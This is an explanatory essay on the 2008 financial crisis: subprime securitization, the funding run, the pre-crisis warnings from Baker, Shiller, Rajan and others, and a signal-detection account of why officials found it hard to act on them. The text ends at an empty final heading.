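# Why warnings of systemic risk went unheeded before the 2008 financial crisis

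## The 2008 crisis and the mortgage system behind it

The financial crisis of 2008 was a breakdown of credit that started in American home lending and spread to banks, insurers and money markets in the United States and Europe. US house prices fell by nearly 30 percent on average, the US stock market had lost about half its value by early 2009, and American employers cut nearly nine million jobs. In the years before, economists, officials and analysts inside banks had warned that houses were overpriced, that many recent loans would fail if prices dropped, and that financial firms were exposed to both risks, but few institutions changed their practices. Much of the evidence available at the time lay in the chain of contracts that carried investors' money to home buyers.

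### One loan and the people who carried its risk

A subprime mortgage is a home loan to a borrower whose credit record or finances rule out standard terms. Lenders made about $600 billion of these loans in 2006, a fifth of all US mortgage lending, and sold at least three-quarters of them. Ashcraft and Schuermann (2008), two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined one batch of 3,949 loans worth $881 million in detail in *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit*. New Century Financial, then the country's second-largest subprime lender, had made the loans in the spring of 2006.

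The average loan in the batch was about $223,000. A little over half the money was in one type of loan, whose rate was fixed for two years and floated afterwards. A borrower with a $225,000 loan of this type paid about $1,566 a month at first. Even if market interest rates never moved, the payment would rise to roughly $1,850 in the 25th month and $2,070 in the 31st. A household that began by spending 40 percent of its gross income on the mortgage would end up spending almost 53 percent. According to Ashcraft and Schuermann, the lender probably made such a loan because it expected the borrower to refinance, meaning to pay it off with a new loan, before the payments rose.

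Whether the borrower could refinance depended on the price of the house. The economist Gary Gorton, in *The Panic of 2007*, sets this out in a stylized two-period model. The borrower starts with no stake in the house. If its price rises during the first period, the borrower now owns part of its value, has become a safer customer, and gets a second loan. If the price falls, no lender will step in and the borrower defaults. Write γ for the probability that prices rise, E(L₁) for the lender's expected profit on the first loan and E(L₂) for the expected profit on the second. The lender's total expected profit is then

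E(L₁) + γE(L₂).

The loan can be worth making even if the first term is negative, provided the lender thinks γ is high enough. So the lender, like the borrower, was betting on house prices. The bet paid off between 1998 and 2006, when prices rose and borrowers refinanced at least half of all subprime loans within five years.

New Century sold the loans before it knew whether borrowers would repay them. A subsidiary of the investment bank Goldman Sachs bought them and sold them to a trust, a legal entity that existed only to hold them. The trust raised the money by selling investors claims on the borrowers' payments. This process is called securitization. New Century's only remaining obligation was to buy back loans that did not meet the guarantees it had given about them, which it could do only if it had enough capital.

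The claims came in layers, called tranches. Junior tranches earn more interest than senior ones but take losses first. The rating agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's, which were paid by the deal's arranger and not by the investors, gave their top grade, AAA, to the senior 79 percent of this pool. Investors in that portion would lose principal only if losses exceeded about 20 percent of the pool. A tranche near the bottom was rated BBB, close to the lowest grade that cautious funds may hold. It covered 1.25 percent of the pool, with less than 4 percent beneath it to absorb losses, apart from any surplus interest from the loans.

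Few investors wanted slivers like that. Bankers solved this with the collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, a second pool that was often built from the junior tranches of many mortgage securities and then divided into tranches again. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter in the report of the official US inquiry, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, quotes a Credit Suisse banker who told an industry conference, "So we created the investor." Most of the new tranches again got AAA ratings, because bankers and rating agencies assumed that securities from different deals and regions would seldom go bad together. The commission also traced part of one Citigroup mortgage security into a CDO named Kleros Real Estate Funding III, and found that at least half of the Kleros III tranches rated below AAA went into other CDOs.

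The riskiest-looking pieces had thus found buyers, but much of the supposedly safest risk stayed with the banks. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS often kept the most senior tranches of the CDOs they arranged, and later took some of the largest losses on them.

Credit default swaps moved the risk once more. In such a swap, one party pays a regular premium and the other promises to cover losses on a named security. The insurance company American International Group (AIG) sold many of these promises on CDO tranches. In Gorton's example, a bank borrows at 0.05 percentage points over a benchmark rate, buys an AAA tranche that pays 0.30 points over it, spends 0.15 points on protection, and keeps 0.10 points with apparently no risk. The bond stays on the bank's books, but the seller of protection now bears the risk of default, and the bank is covered only if that seller can pay.

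Neither side of a swap had to own the bond. CDOs issued from 2005 to 2007 took on about $30 billion of exposure to BBB subprime tranches from 2006, according to Federal Reserve calculations that Gorton reproduces. Issuers had created less than $16 billion of those tranches. Each swap had a party on the opposite side, so the total risk did not grow, but nobody outside a trade knew who had ended up with it.

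### From the price peak to September 2008

The sequence took a little over two years.

- 2006: House prices stopped rising and began to slip. By the third quarter of 2007 the main national index stood 4.5 percent below its level of a year earlier, the largest drop since the series began in 1988.
- Late 2006 and 2007: Borrowers fell behind. The share of subprime loans with late payments, 10.3 percent in mid-2005, reached 13.3 percent at the end of 2006 and 17.3 percent a year later. Among prime borrowers it reached 3.2 percent.
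- January and February 2007: Subprime securities lost value in public view. The ABX, a family of indices launched a year earlier, tracked the cost of insuring baskets of twenty subprime securities. One index of BBB tranches fell from 95 to below 75 in two months, Ashcraft and Schuermann report, and stood near 54 in late July.
- April 2007: New Century filed for bankruptcy, a month after it failed to meet its own lenders' demand for more collateral.
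- July 2007: Rating agencies downgraded tranches from almost half of the previous year's deals in first-lien subprime loans, New Century's batch among them. Two hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed.
- August 2007: Short-term lenders pulled back from banks and from the investment vehicles that banks sponsored. This was the start of the panic proper.
- March 2008: Bear Stearns itself lost its short-term funding, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with help from the Federal Reserve.
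- September 2008: The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on the 15th, and the Federal Reserve rescued AIG the next day. The official inquiry used the word "seismic" for this stage of the crisis, as PropertyCasualty360 (2011), an insurance trade publication, reported.

Lehman failed thirteen months after the panic of August 2007. A warning in early 2008 that the system was in danger came after that panic, so it required less foresight than the same warning in 2005.

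### Why limited losses became a panic

By August 2007 the New Century pool had lost 0.25 percent of its original value. Much larger losses were coming, since 7.6 percent of the remaining loans were already in foreclosure. Using a method from UBS, Ashcraft and Schuermann projected losses of 8.6 percent over the pool's life, or about 17 percent on harsher assumptions. Losses of that size would ruin holders of the junior tranches, but neither projection had them reaching the AAA layer. Subprime securities totaled about $730 billion, in a mortgage-backed securities market of about $6 trillion. Losses on that scale are painful, but they would not obviously stop banks from lending to one another.

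Gorton explains the crisis as a bank run without depositors. By then, much of the financial system relied on very short-term loans. Some of this borrowing was commercial paper, unsecured or asset-backed debt that falls due within weeks or months. Much of it was repo, in which a firm sells securities for cash and agrees to buy them back shortly afterwards, so that the securities serve as collateral. Lenders normally renew such loans routinely. When they decline to, the borrower, like a bank facing a run, needs cash at once but owns assets that take years to pay out.

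His most telling evidence is which borrowers lost funding first. The run began with commercial paper issued by off-balance-sheet vehicles, including structured investment vehicles, which banks set up to borrow short-term and buy long-term, highly rated securities. Standard & Poor's reviewed their holdings that August and found that subprime and home-equity securities made up about 2 percent of the total, and CDOs of asset-backed securities another 0.3 percent. Lenders still refused to renew their loans. A lender who wanted to know whether a particular vehicle was exposed to loans made in 2006 would have had to examine its CDO tranches, the hundred or more mortgage securities behind those tranches, and the thousands of loans behind each security. Nobody could do that in practice, and a lender lost very little by refusing to renew.

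The ABX matters here because it gave everyone the same information at the same time. Before 2006, only the parties to a trade knew its price for subprime risk. Once the index fell, every lender knew that subprime securities had lost value and that other lenders knew it too, but they could not tell from the index where the losses were. Gorton admits that this part of the account is conjecture.

The refusal to lend then spread to assets that had little to do with subprime loans. Repo lenders stopped trusting ratings on anything securitized and reasoned that collateral nobody would buy was no protection. The gap between the three-month interbank lending rate and the expected overnight rate was normally about 0.11 percentage points. It rose from 0.15 on August 8 to more than 0.50 two days later. By December the market for asset-backed commercial paper had shrunk by about a third, or $404 billion.

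Firms that could not borrow had to sell assets. Their sales pushed prices down, accounting rules made other holders of similar assets write them down to the new prices, and trading partners asked for more collateral, which forced further sales. One hedge fund sued the bank Wachovia after a demand for $750,000 of collateral on a swap grew to $8.2 million. AIG faced growing collateral demands on an enormous scale, while its securities-lending business also drained its cash. In 2008 the Bank of England estimated eventual subprime losses at $170 billion based on borrowers' projected payments, but at $380 billion based on market prices. Gorton attributes the difference to the absence of buyers. Both estimates predate the worst of the recession, which caused more defaults.

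Credit losses are what lenders lose when borrowers don't repay. Systemic risk is the risk that the whole financial system stops working. A modest credit loss can cause such a failure through contagion, the spread of losses or withdrawals from one firm or market to others.

Gorton wrote before Lehman failed, and his paper describes a mechanism without testing it statistically. His own figures also allow another explanation. The structured investment vehicles had 41.5 percent of their money in the debt of financial firms, so the lenders who stopped funding them may have been worried about banks in general rather than confused by complex mortgage securities. The main rival account at the time blamed incentives, arguing that mortgage lenders who sell their loans stop caring whether anyone repays them. Gorton replies that lenders and arrangers lost billions themselves, and that securities built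 on car loans or credit cards, where the same incentives apply, did not fail in the same way. This seems too quick as a defense of the lending. Ashcraft and Schuermann trace how investors relied on ratings, how arrangers then had less reason to check the loans, and how lenders came to exploit the gaps in the rating agencies' models. But careless lending mostly explains why the loans were bad. It is hard to explain why vehicles with 2 percent of their money in subprime lost their funding without some version of the run Gorton describes.

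### Three questions a forecaster could get right or wrong

Anyone looking at this system in 2005 or 2006 faced three separate questions: whether house prices would fall, whether the loans would then default in large numbers, and whether the losses would spread through the financial system.

People could foresee one part of the crisis without foreseeing the others. Someone could expect house prices to fall and still think that people with jobs would keep paying for the homes they lived in. Someone else could foresee mass defaults without a fall in prices, since the New Century borrower needed prices to keep rising. One 2007 study that Ashcraft and Schuermann discuss estimated that payment increases alone would cause 12 percent of subprime loans to default with flat prices and full employment. A person could be right about both prices and defaults and still expect the damage to be limited to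 investors in the junior tranches. And an economist with no opinion about housing could worry that too many firms depended on overnight borrowing, whatever the trigger for a crisis might be.

Gorton writes that people in the market widely suspected a housing bubble and understood that their securities depended on house prices. They disagreed about when prices would turn and what would follow. House prices, rents and incomes were public, and data on individual loans was available to those who paid for it or asked. But forecasting how losses would spread required knowing who had sold protection to whom, who held the senior tranches, and which lenders would refuse to renew their loans in a panic. No firm or regulator had all of that information in one place.

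## What the public warnings said

By 2003 the popular press was full of speculation that American house prices were about to collapse, as Case and Shiller noted in *Is There a Bubble in the Housing Market?* (2003). The Economist had run articles called "House of Cards" and "Betting the House". But a central banker or a bank's risk manager who read these warnings still had to decide whether to take action with serious downsides, and the best-known warnings varied widely in how much they helped with that decision.

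Someone who wants others to act on a warning has to tell them five things: the event, the mechanism, the probability, the time horizon, and the action to take. The description of the event must be definite enough that people can later agree whether it happened. The mechanism is the series of steps that lead to the event, which listeners need in order to check the reasoning and see whether they are exposed.

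A warning without a probability or a time horizon may still be correct, but it is harder to use, because precautions cost money. Suppose a precaution costs C and would avert a loss L, which has probability p of occurring while the precaution is in force. On average, the precaution pays for itself when pL > C, so a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion loss would justify spending up to $10 billion. Nobody can do this calculation without p, or tell when a warning has failed if it gives no horizon.

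### House prices: Baker and Shiller

*The Run-Up in Home Prices* (2002), by Dean Baker, an economist at a small Washington think tank, was the earliest of the famous warnings and one of the most specific. Baker compared house prices with rents and found that since 1995 prices had risen 29 percent more than general inflation, while rents had outpaced it by less than 10 percent. Similar gaps in the late 1970s and late 1980s had closed. If Americans simply wanted more housing, rents should have climbed too, but the rental vacancy rate was the highest since records began in 1960. Baker could not explain the gap by cheap borrowing either, because mortgage rates after inflation were not clearly lower than in 1993.

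Baker therefore expected prices to fall by 11 percent if half the gap closed and by 22 percent if all of it did. In the worse case, homeowners would lose $2,638 billion. Consumption would drop by about $158 billion a year, at an estimated six cents per dollar of lost housing wealth, and home building would fall by $136 billion. Together, these declines would cut demand by 2.9 percent of GDP, enough to raise unemployment by about 1.5 percentage points. Many owners would also owe more than their homes were worth and stop paying their mortgages, which would put "serious stress" on the banks.

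Four years before the peak, Baker linked falling house prices to defaults and damage to the financial system. He worked out the loss of consumer spending in detail but gave the banks only a few sentences, with nothing about securitization or short-term funding. He gave no probability for the fall in prices and wrote as if it was certain. He expected price growth to slow "in the months ahead" and prices to drop some months later, but they kept rising until 2006. Even at its low in 2012, the main national index was above its August 2002 level, before adjusting for inflation. His main remedy was stimulus to reduce the economic damage.

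Harvard's Joint Center for Housing Studies answered this case by arguing that household incomes had grown almost as fast as house prices between 1991 and 2001, and that after a boom, prices usually lag behind inflation without falling outright. Baker (2003), in *An Analysis of The Harvard Center's Case Against the Housing Bubble*, set out to rebut the study point by point. The 1991 starting date matters because Baker dated the run-up from 1995.

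Robert Shiller, a Yale economist, had warned about technology shares in 2000. He and Karl Case later surveyed people who had bought homes in 2002 in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Boston and Milwaukee. In all four cities the average buyer expected prices to rise by more than 10 percent a year for a decade. In a column for Project Syndicate, Shiller recalled that casual talk and shared excitement had driven many purchases in the boom of 1988, and that buyers could not agree on why prices were rising. People who buy because they expect prices to rise push prices up, and this feedback can also run in reverse. In 2003, however, Case and Shiller still thought a nationwide fall was unlikely. They expected prices to turn at different times in different cities, which would soften the effect on the economy.

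Two years later Shiller was more worried. For the second edition of *Irrational Exuberance* (2005), he compiled a series of American house prices going back to 1890. After inflation, houses cost about as much in the mid-1990s as they had a century before. Then, by the index he and Case had developed, real prices rose 72 percent between early 1997 and early 2005. Shiller wrote that a fall in prices could bankrupt many households, then financial institutions, and perhaps cause a worldwide recession. He thought this outcome was avoidable but a more serious risk than most people admitted, and he didn't estimate its probability more precisely than that. In August 2005 he told the New York Times that real prices could drop 40 percent over the next generation. As a remedy, he promoted a market in which people could insure themselves against falling house prices, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange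 opened one in May 2006.

### Credit booms and derivatives: Borio, White and Buffett

In August 2003, Claudio Borio and William White of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, presented *Whither Monetary and Financial Stability?* (2004) at the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference. Central banks raise interest rates when consumer prices accelerate, and in earlier decades this had also tended to stop credit booms. Borio and White argued that success against inflation had removed this check, so credit and asset prices could now push each other up for years while inflation stayed low, until the boom collapsed and lenders failed. They wanted central banks to be ready to raise rates against such a boom even with inflation under control, and supervisors to make banks build up reserves in good times.

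This warning described a type of event, without giving a probability or date or singling out American mortgages. Raising rates was also contentious because it would eliminate jobs immediately in return for an uncertain benefit later. The dispute continued after the crisis. In *Did Central Banks Cause the Last Financial Crisis?*, Turner (2017) still opposed setting rates above what the economic outlook warrants for the sake of financial stability.

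In his February 2003 letter to shareholders, the investor Warren Buffett called derivatives "financial weapons of mass destruction". He wrote from experience, as his company, Berkshire Hathaway, was trying to close a derivatives dealer it had acquired along with the reinsurer General Re. After ten months of winding down, the dealer still had more than 14,000 contracts with 672 counterparties.

Buffett's explanation of how derivatives could destroy a firm was more useful than his well-known phrase for them, "financial weapons of mass destruction." Many derivatives contracts require a firm to hand over collateral as soon as a rating agency downgrades it. The firm then needs cash when it is already weak, which can lead to further downgrades and collateral demands until it fails. Buffett added that credit risk had become concentrated in a few dealers who traded heavily with one another, so trouble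 at one could quickly spread to the rest. AIG got into trouble in much this way in 2008. Buffett did not connect these risks to housing, or say how likely a crisis was or when it might happen. Berkshire was getting out of the derivatives business, and he left it to regulators to work out what everyone else should do.

### Rajan at Jackson Hole

The Jackson Hole meeting of August 2005 was a tribute to Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire after eighteen years as chairman of the Federal Reserve. In the session on financial markets, Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005), in which he argued that financial development might have increased risk.

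Rajan's argument starts with how fund managers were paid. A typical hedge fund manager received 1 percent of the assets each year plus 20 percent of any gains above a minimum, which was often zero. If a $100 million fund has an even chance of gaining or losing $20 million, the gamble is worth nothing on average to the investors. But the manager earns an extra $4 million if it succeeds and gives nothing back if it fails, for an average gain of $2 million. Investors strengthened the incentive to gamble by putting large sums into funds that beat the market and being slower to leave those that did poorly.

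Such a manager is most attracted to risks that investors can't see. Rajan concentrated on tail risk, the risk of an outcome that is unlikely but very costly. Someone who sells guarantees against a company's default collects premiums nearly every year and looks highly skilled until the company fails. Insurers and pension funds were already selling such guarantees through credit derivatives. Rajan also pointed to hedge funds that bet on small differences between bond prices. In their worst month from 1990 to 1997, these funds lost 2.58 percent on average. After Russia defaulted in 1998, they lost more than 6 percent in both September and October.

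Managers also had reason to copy one another, since someone who loses money along with everybody else usually keeps the job. This herding drives prices away from what the assets are worth and makes a sudden fall more likely, and the sellers of guarantees have bet against such a fall. Low interest rates increase the temptation both to sell guarantees and to copy other managers.

Rajan then asked whether banks could contain the damage, as they had in 1998. When companies could no longer sell commercial paper that year, nervous investors moved their cash into banks, and the banks lent it to those companies. He doubted that this would work again, because banks now held risky remnants of the loans they sold and needed active markets to hedge them. If banks suffered credit losses and nobody knew where the losses lay, he wrote, "the inter-bank market could freeze up", as it did two years later.

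Rajan was less accurate about which assets would sink the banks. He thought that banks typically kept the first losses on loans they had sold, but some of their worst losses came from the senior CDO tranches they had kept. He said little about housing. He remarked that in a boom banks would supply whatever mortgages people wanted, even risky ones, and in the spoken version, *The Greenspan Era* (2005), he listed high house prices around the world among his concerns. In the same passage he described financial markets as "in extremely healthy shape".

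Rajan did not say when a meltdown might happen. He said he did not know its probability, only that it was probably small and had grown. In terms of pL > C, the potential loss (L) was large and its probability (p) unknown, so he looked for precautions with a low cost (C). He suggested that fund managers put perhaps 10 percent of their pay into the funds they ran and leave it there until a year after they quit. He also suggested that supervisors might extend their oversight to hedge funds and require larger down payments from home buyers after a long rise in prices.

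Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, had already commented on a draft. His formal reply, *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005), is mostly argument. He began by arguing that investors can take more risk without making the system more fragile, provided the risk goes to people who want it and can bear it. Events from 2001 to 2003 seemed to confirm this, because lenders kept lending even as share prices collapsed and defaults rose. This was reasonable but limited evidence. Rajan had already asked whether those shocks had tested the right part of the system, since a fall in shares may do less harm than trouble in credit.

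Kohn also noted that asset prices had not become more volatile over twenty-five years and that option prices implied continued calm. But this evidence fits both men's theories, because if managers were selling insurance against disasters, markets would look calm until a disaster came.

Kohn and Rajan disagreed most directly about whether self-interest would lead firms to restrain their employees. Kohn expected banks and fund companies, which were in business for the long term, to stop employees from endangering the firm's reputation. Rajan had argued that a manager who follows the crowd into a crash can blame the crash and find another job, and that existing investors benefit when high short-term returns attract new money. Kohn found this unconvincing but offered no data on how firms actually paid people. He did give a good reason to distrust rules about pay, even if Rajan was right about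 the danger. After Congress used the tax code in 1993 to discourage some forms of executive pay, companies shifted to stock options, which probably contributed to later scandals.

Kohn also believed that central banks could cushion a crisis in markets more easily than one in banks, by cutting rates and supplying cash. The Federal Reserve started doing both in 2007, but the system still broke down in September 2008.

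Other parts of Kohn's reply were closer to dismissal. He declined to share Rajan's "nostalgia" for a system dominated by banks and cited Japan's long banking crisis as evidence against it, although Rajan had said that he did not want to go back. Kohn also objected to changing monetary policy to discourage risk-taking, partly because it would break with Greenspan's "tradition of policy excellence". The economist Paul Krugman, quoted in Credit Writedowns' *Who is Raghuram Rajan?*, was struck by the obsequiousness toward Greenspan, though he allowed that the event was a sort of celebration. Kohn did concede that markets might be complacent and that people might overrate what central banks could do.

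Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary and then president of Harvard, spoke from the floor and was harsher. He called the paper's premise "largely misguided" and, in the published transcript, "slightly lead-eyed", apparently a mishearing of "Luddite". He compared finance to transport, arguing that modern travelers are much better off than people who walked, even though the airports and networks they depend on can fail spectacularly. Summers accepted that markets can amplify their own movements, but he objected to the paper's restrictive tone, which he thought would encourage bad policy in many countries. His comparison is a fair defense of innovation in general, but it does not address Rajan's claim about hidden tail risk, and air travel became safe partly through strict regulation.

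Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, defended Rajan against what he called an "unremitting attack" and agreed that traders' pay was lopsided. By January 2009 the exchange had become a morality tale, and Salon asked who looked silly now in the subtitle of *Yet another doomsayer gets his day in the sun* (2009). Kohn had read the warning before almost anyone else and thought it was wrong, but the tale makes it sound as if the audience hadn't listened.

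### Roubini, and Bezemer's list of those who foresaw the crisis

Unlike the others, Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, gave a probability and a date. In the summer of 2006 he put the chance of an American recession in 2007 at 70 percent, and in September he made his case at the International Monetary Fund. He argued that a housing slump would cut construction and stop families from borrowing against their homes, while expensive oil and earlier interest-rate increases squeezed them further. He also raised the possibility of damage to mortgage lenders and the wider financial system, but his 70 percent estimate was only for a recession. The recession began in December 2007, within the year he had forecast. Roubini expected the Federal Reserve to cut rates but thought the cuts would fail, which left policymakers with little to do.

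In 2009 Dirk Bezemer, an economist at the University of Groningen, tried to establish who had really seen the crisis coming. He was answering officials who said that nobody had, and took "No One Saw This Coming" as his ironic title. To qualify, a forecaster had to meet four conditions:

- explain how he or she reached the conclusion;
- go beyond a fall in property prices and show how it would cause a recession;
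- have made the prediction personally and in public;
- attach some timing to it.

"No One Saw This Coming", a 2009 paper by Dirk Bezemer, lists twelve people who publicly predicted a recession caused by a housing crash and explained their reasoning: Dean Baker, Wynne Godley, Fred Harrison, Michael Hudson, Eric Janszen, Steve Keen, Jakob Brøchner Madsen, Jens Kjaer Sørensen, Kurt Richebächer, Nouriel Roubini, Peter Schiff and Robert Shiller. The list does not include Raghuram Rajan, Warren Buffett, Claudio Borio or William White.

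Bezemer found that these people had a way of thinking in common. They kept financial wealth separate from the real economy, followed the credit that paid for both, and worried about the debt that grew alongside rising asset prices. Godley, a British economist, did this most formally. He started from an accounting identity:

(S − I) + (T − G) = CA.

A country's current account is roughly the balance of its trade and income with the rest of the world. It equals private saving minus private investment, plus taxes minus government spending. The United States then had a current-account deficit of about 6 percent of GDP, so the private sector and the government together were spending about 6 percent of GDP more than they earned. Households did much of the extra borrowing. Godley reasoned that they could not go deeper into debt forever, and that spending would fall when they stopped.

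The identity implies that something has to change, but not what. Households might cut their borrowing, or foreigners might stop lending to America and send the dollar down. This is why critics object that many of the people now credited with foresight expected a different crisis. Schiff told investors to get out of American assets before the dollar collapsed. Roubini and Brad Setser warned in early 2005 of a hard landing for the dollar in 2005 or 2006. Baker called the dollar a bubble as well. The worry was respectable enough that the program the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City (2005) printed for the Greenspan conference included a paper on how current-account imbalances would end.

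When the crisis came, investors rushed into US government debt and the dollar rose. Schiff's clients, who had moved into foreign shares, did badly. The mistaken forecast about the dollar matters most when judging whether banks could have acted on the warnings. A bank that feared a fall in the dollar would have bought foreign assets, whereas to protect itself against mortgage defaults it would have sold its CDO tranches. Forecasters who expected both still deserve credit for their work on household debt, but a listener in 2005 had no obvious way to tell which prediction to believe.

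Bezemer's second condition also requires a forecaster to have predicted a recession, not a financial panic. Someone could meet it by predicting a recession in which poorer homeowners spent less but no bank failed. His criteria select forecasts that came true, so they can't distinguish skill from luck.

### Prices, defaults and spread

The table compares the six warnings on the five features. The last column shows how far each warning went along the chain from house prices to defaults to the financial system.

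| Warning | Event | Mechanism | Probability | Horizon | Action | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker, 2002 | House prices fall 11–22% | Prices return into line with rents | None; treated as certain | Months | Stimulus | Prices, defaults, bank stress |
| Shiller, 2005 | Large price falls, perhaps world recession | Buyers' expectations reverse | "Not inevitable" | Up to a generation | Insurance against price falls | Prices, bankruptcies, failing lenders |
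| Borio and White, 2003–04 | Bust after a credit boom | Low inflation leaves booms unchecked | None | None | Higher rates, bank reserves | Asset prices and spread, in general terms |
| Buffett, 2003 | Chain of dealer failures | Downgrades trigger collateral demands | None | None | Leave the business | Spread |
| Rajan, 2005 | Financial meltdown | Pay rewards tail risk and herding | Small, unknown | None | Managers' own money at stake, wider supervision | Spread |
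| Roubini, 2006 | US recession | Housing slump cuts spending | 70% | 2007 | Little expected to work | Prices; defaults and spread as risks |

Baker and Shiller connected all three links, but each gave the last one only a few sentences. Rajan and Buffett explained the last link well but did not start from American mortgages. Together, the first half of Baker's argument and the second half of Rajan's would have given a reader a fair sketch of 2007, though not of which firms held the risk. The middle link, the quality of the loans themselves, worried officials such as the Federal Reserve governor Edward Gramlich and some of the banks' own employees more than it did most of these better-known figures. Roubini published the whole chain, as twelve steps to a financial disaster, in February 2008, six months after the panic began.

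## Telling a real warning from a false alarm

Economists warn of some disaster nearly every year, and before 2008 the warnings about housing competed with equally respectable warnings about the dollar. One explanation for the inaction is that officials could not tell a good warning from the many that come to nothing. Signal detection theory, which studies such problems, treats an observer's ability to tell danger from calm as separate from the amount of evidence the observer demands before raising the alarm.

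### Sensitivity and the threshold for an alarm

Engineers developed signal detection theory for radar operators, who had to decide whether a faint blip was an aircraft or interference. David Green and John Swets extended it to human perception in a classic 1966 textbook.

Suppose an official tracks one number each year, such as how much faster lending has grown than the economy. The number varies in calm years, and in the years before a crisis it varies around a higher average. If each group of years is drawn as a bell curve, the curves overlap, so the number is higher in some calm years than in some pre-crisis years. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the official's sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). The number is useless when d′ is 0, because the curves coincide, but at a d′ of 3 the official would rarely mistake one kind of year for the other.

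The official also has to choose a criterion, the level at which to raise the alarm. Each year then ends in one of four ways: a hit (an alarm, then a crisis), a miss (a crisis without an alarm), a false alarm (an alarm without a crisis), or a correct rejection (neither). Let H be the share of crises that an alarm preceded, and F the share of calm years in which it sounded anyway. If both curves have the same width,

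d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve.

Lowering the criterion increases both hits and false alarms. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, illustrate this with "superforecasters", the most accurate participants in a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies. They put the superforecasters' sensitivity, d′, very roughly at 1.0. At that level, forecasters who catch half of all events also raise false alarms in 16 percent of cases where no event occurs. The false-alarm rate rises to 50 percent if they catch 84 percent of events, and to 90 percent if they catch 99 percent. Ordinary forecasters, with a d′ of about 0.5, would have a false-alarm rate of 31 percent when they caught half the events.

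An institution that misses a crisis may thus have been poor at telling real warnings from false ones, or may have set too strict a criterion for acting on them. Tetlock and colleagues would leave the first problem to forecasters and the second to policymakers, since the criterion depends on how bad each kind of error is. They were answering Nassim Taleb and his coauthors, who had dismissed forecasting tournaments as no guide to catastrophes. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the tournament's questions concerned events with chances between 10 and 90 percent, and that nobody had tested whether the same people could judge much rarer ones. But guarding against every imaginable catastrophe would cost too much, so anyone who chooses which ones to guard against is already judging probabilities, openly or not.

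### Why a probably false alarm can deserve a response

Consider a country where a financial crisis begins in 4 percent of years, and an alarm with an 80 percent hit rate and a 20 percent false-alarm rate. Its d′ is about 1.7, well above the superforecasters' figure. In 1,000 such years there are 40 crises, and the alarm precedes 32 of them. It also sounds in 192 of the 960 calm years. Only 32 of the 224 alarms are right:

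P(crisis | alarm) = (0.04 × 0.80) / (0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.20) ≈ 14 percent.

Most people expect a much higher figure because they consider the alarm's accuracy but forget the base rate, which is how often crises happen overall. The alarm is still informative, since the chance of a crisis is about 1 percent in years when it doesn't go off.

Whether 14 percent is enough to act on depends on the costs. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs A, taking precautions is better on average when

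pM > (1 − p)A, which means p > A / (A + M).

If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1/11, or about 9 percent. This is the rule pL > C in another form, because a false alarm wastes the cost of the precaution, C, while a miss costs the avoidable loss minus the cost of the precaution, L − C.

So the official should act on this alarm even though six out of seven alarms will be false. If one false alarm costs 1, acting on every alarm over the 1,000 years costs 272, of which 192 comes from false alarms and 80 from the eight crises the alarm misses. Ignoring every alarm costs 400, and taking precautions every year costs 960.

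A less accurate alarm might not be worth heeding. An alarm with a 50 percent hit rate and the superforecasters' sensitivity would mean a 12 percent chance of crisis, still above the threshold. With the ordinary forecasters' sensitivity, the chance would be 6 percent, and the official would do better to wait.

An official who follows this policy will look foolish six times for every success. Borio and Lowe anticipated this problem five years before the crisis, in the working paper *Asset prices, financial and monetary stability* (2002). They thought a central bank with an inflation target might want to be almost certain of a danger before raising interest rates, because it would face heavy criticism if the danger turned out not to exist. They expected bank supervisors to get less blame for tightening standards unnecessarily, so supervisors could act on weaker evidence. An institution that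 counts the criticism it will receive as part of A will set its threshold higher than the public would want.

### How signals look before and after the event

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of a missed warning. In 1941 American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and Washington expected war. But the intelligence also pointed to attacks on the Soviet Union and Southeast Asia, and to sabotage in Hawaii. Wohlstetter argued that the relevant signals stand out from this noise only afterwards, when everyone knows which reports mattered. The historian David Kahn later objected that there had been no signal to pick out, because no message the Americans had read mentioned a raid on Pearl Harbor.

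Each account fits part of the 2008 crisis. Officials had plenty of evidence about house prices and several respectable ways to interpret it, but they had very little evidence about which firms would bear the losses or which lenders would panic.

In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how knowing an outcome changes people's estimates of its likelihood. Participants read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while people told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. People told that the Gurkhas had won gave a higher estimate for a Gurkha victory instead. The effect persisted in another experiment, when Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result. He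 and Ruth Beyth also asked students to estimate the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to Beijing and Moscow. Later, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

This hindsight bias makes Baker's and Rajan's papers seem more convincing now than they could have at the time. It may also lead officials to sincerely remember being more worried than they were.

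A current warning, whose outcome nobody knows yet, is a useful comparison. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, warned that the share prices of artificial intelligence companies depend on very ambitious expectations of earnings. These companies are also borrowing more, and they finance one another's purchases in ways that make real demand hard to judge. The review mentions "historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles", according to the World Socialist Web Site's *ECB says financial system recalls subprime bubble that sparked 2008 crisis* (2026). That headline mentions only the subprime parallel, while Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) mentions only the dotcom one. The two parallels are very different warnings, because banks kept lending after technology shares collapsed in 2000 but not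 after subprime securities did. The review's foreword gives no probability or date, and it describes banks as well capitalized and without large direct exposure to AI-related assets. Readers will see the remarks on opaque financing as an unmistakable warning if a banking crisis follows, but will otherwise remember the remarks on bank capital.

### What the indicators could tell an official before 2007

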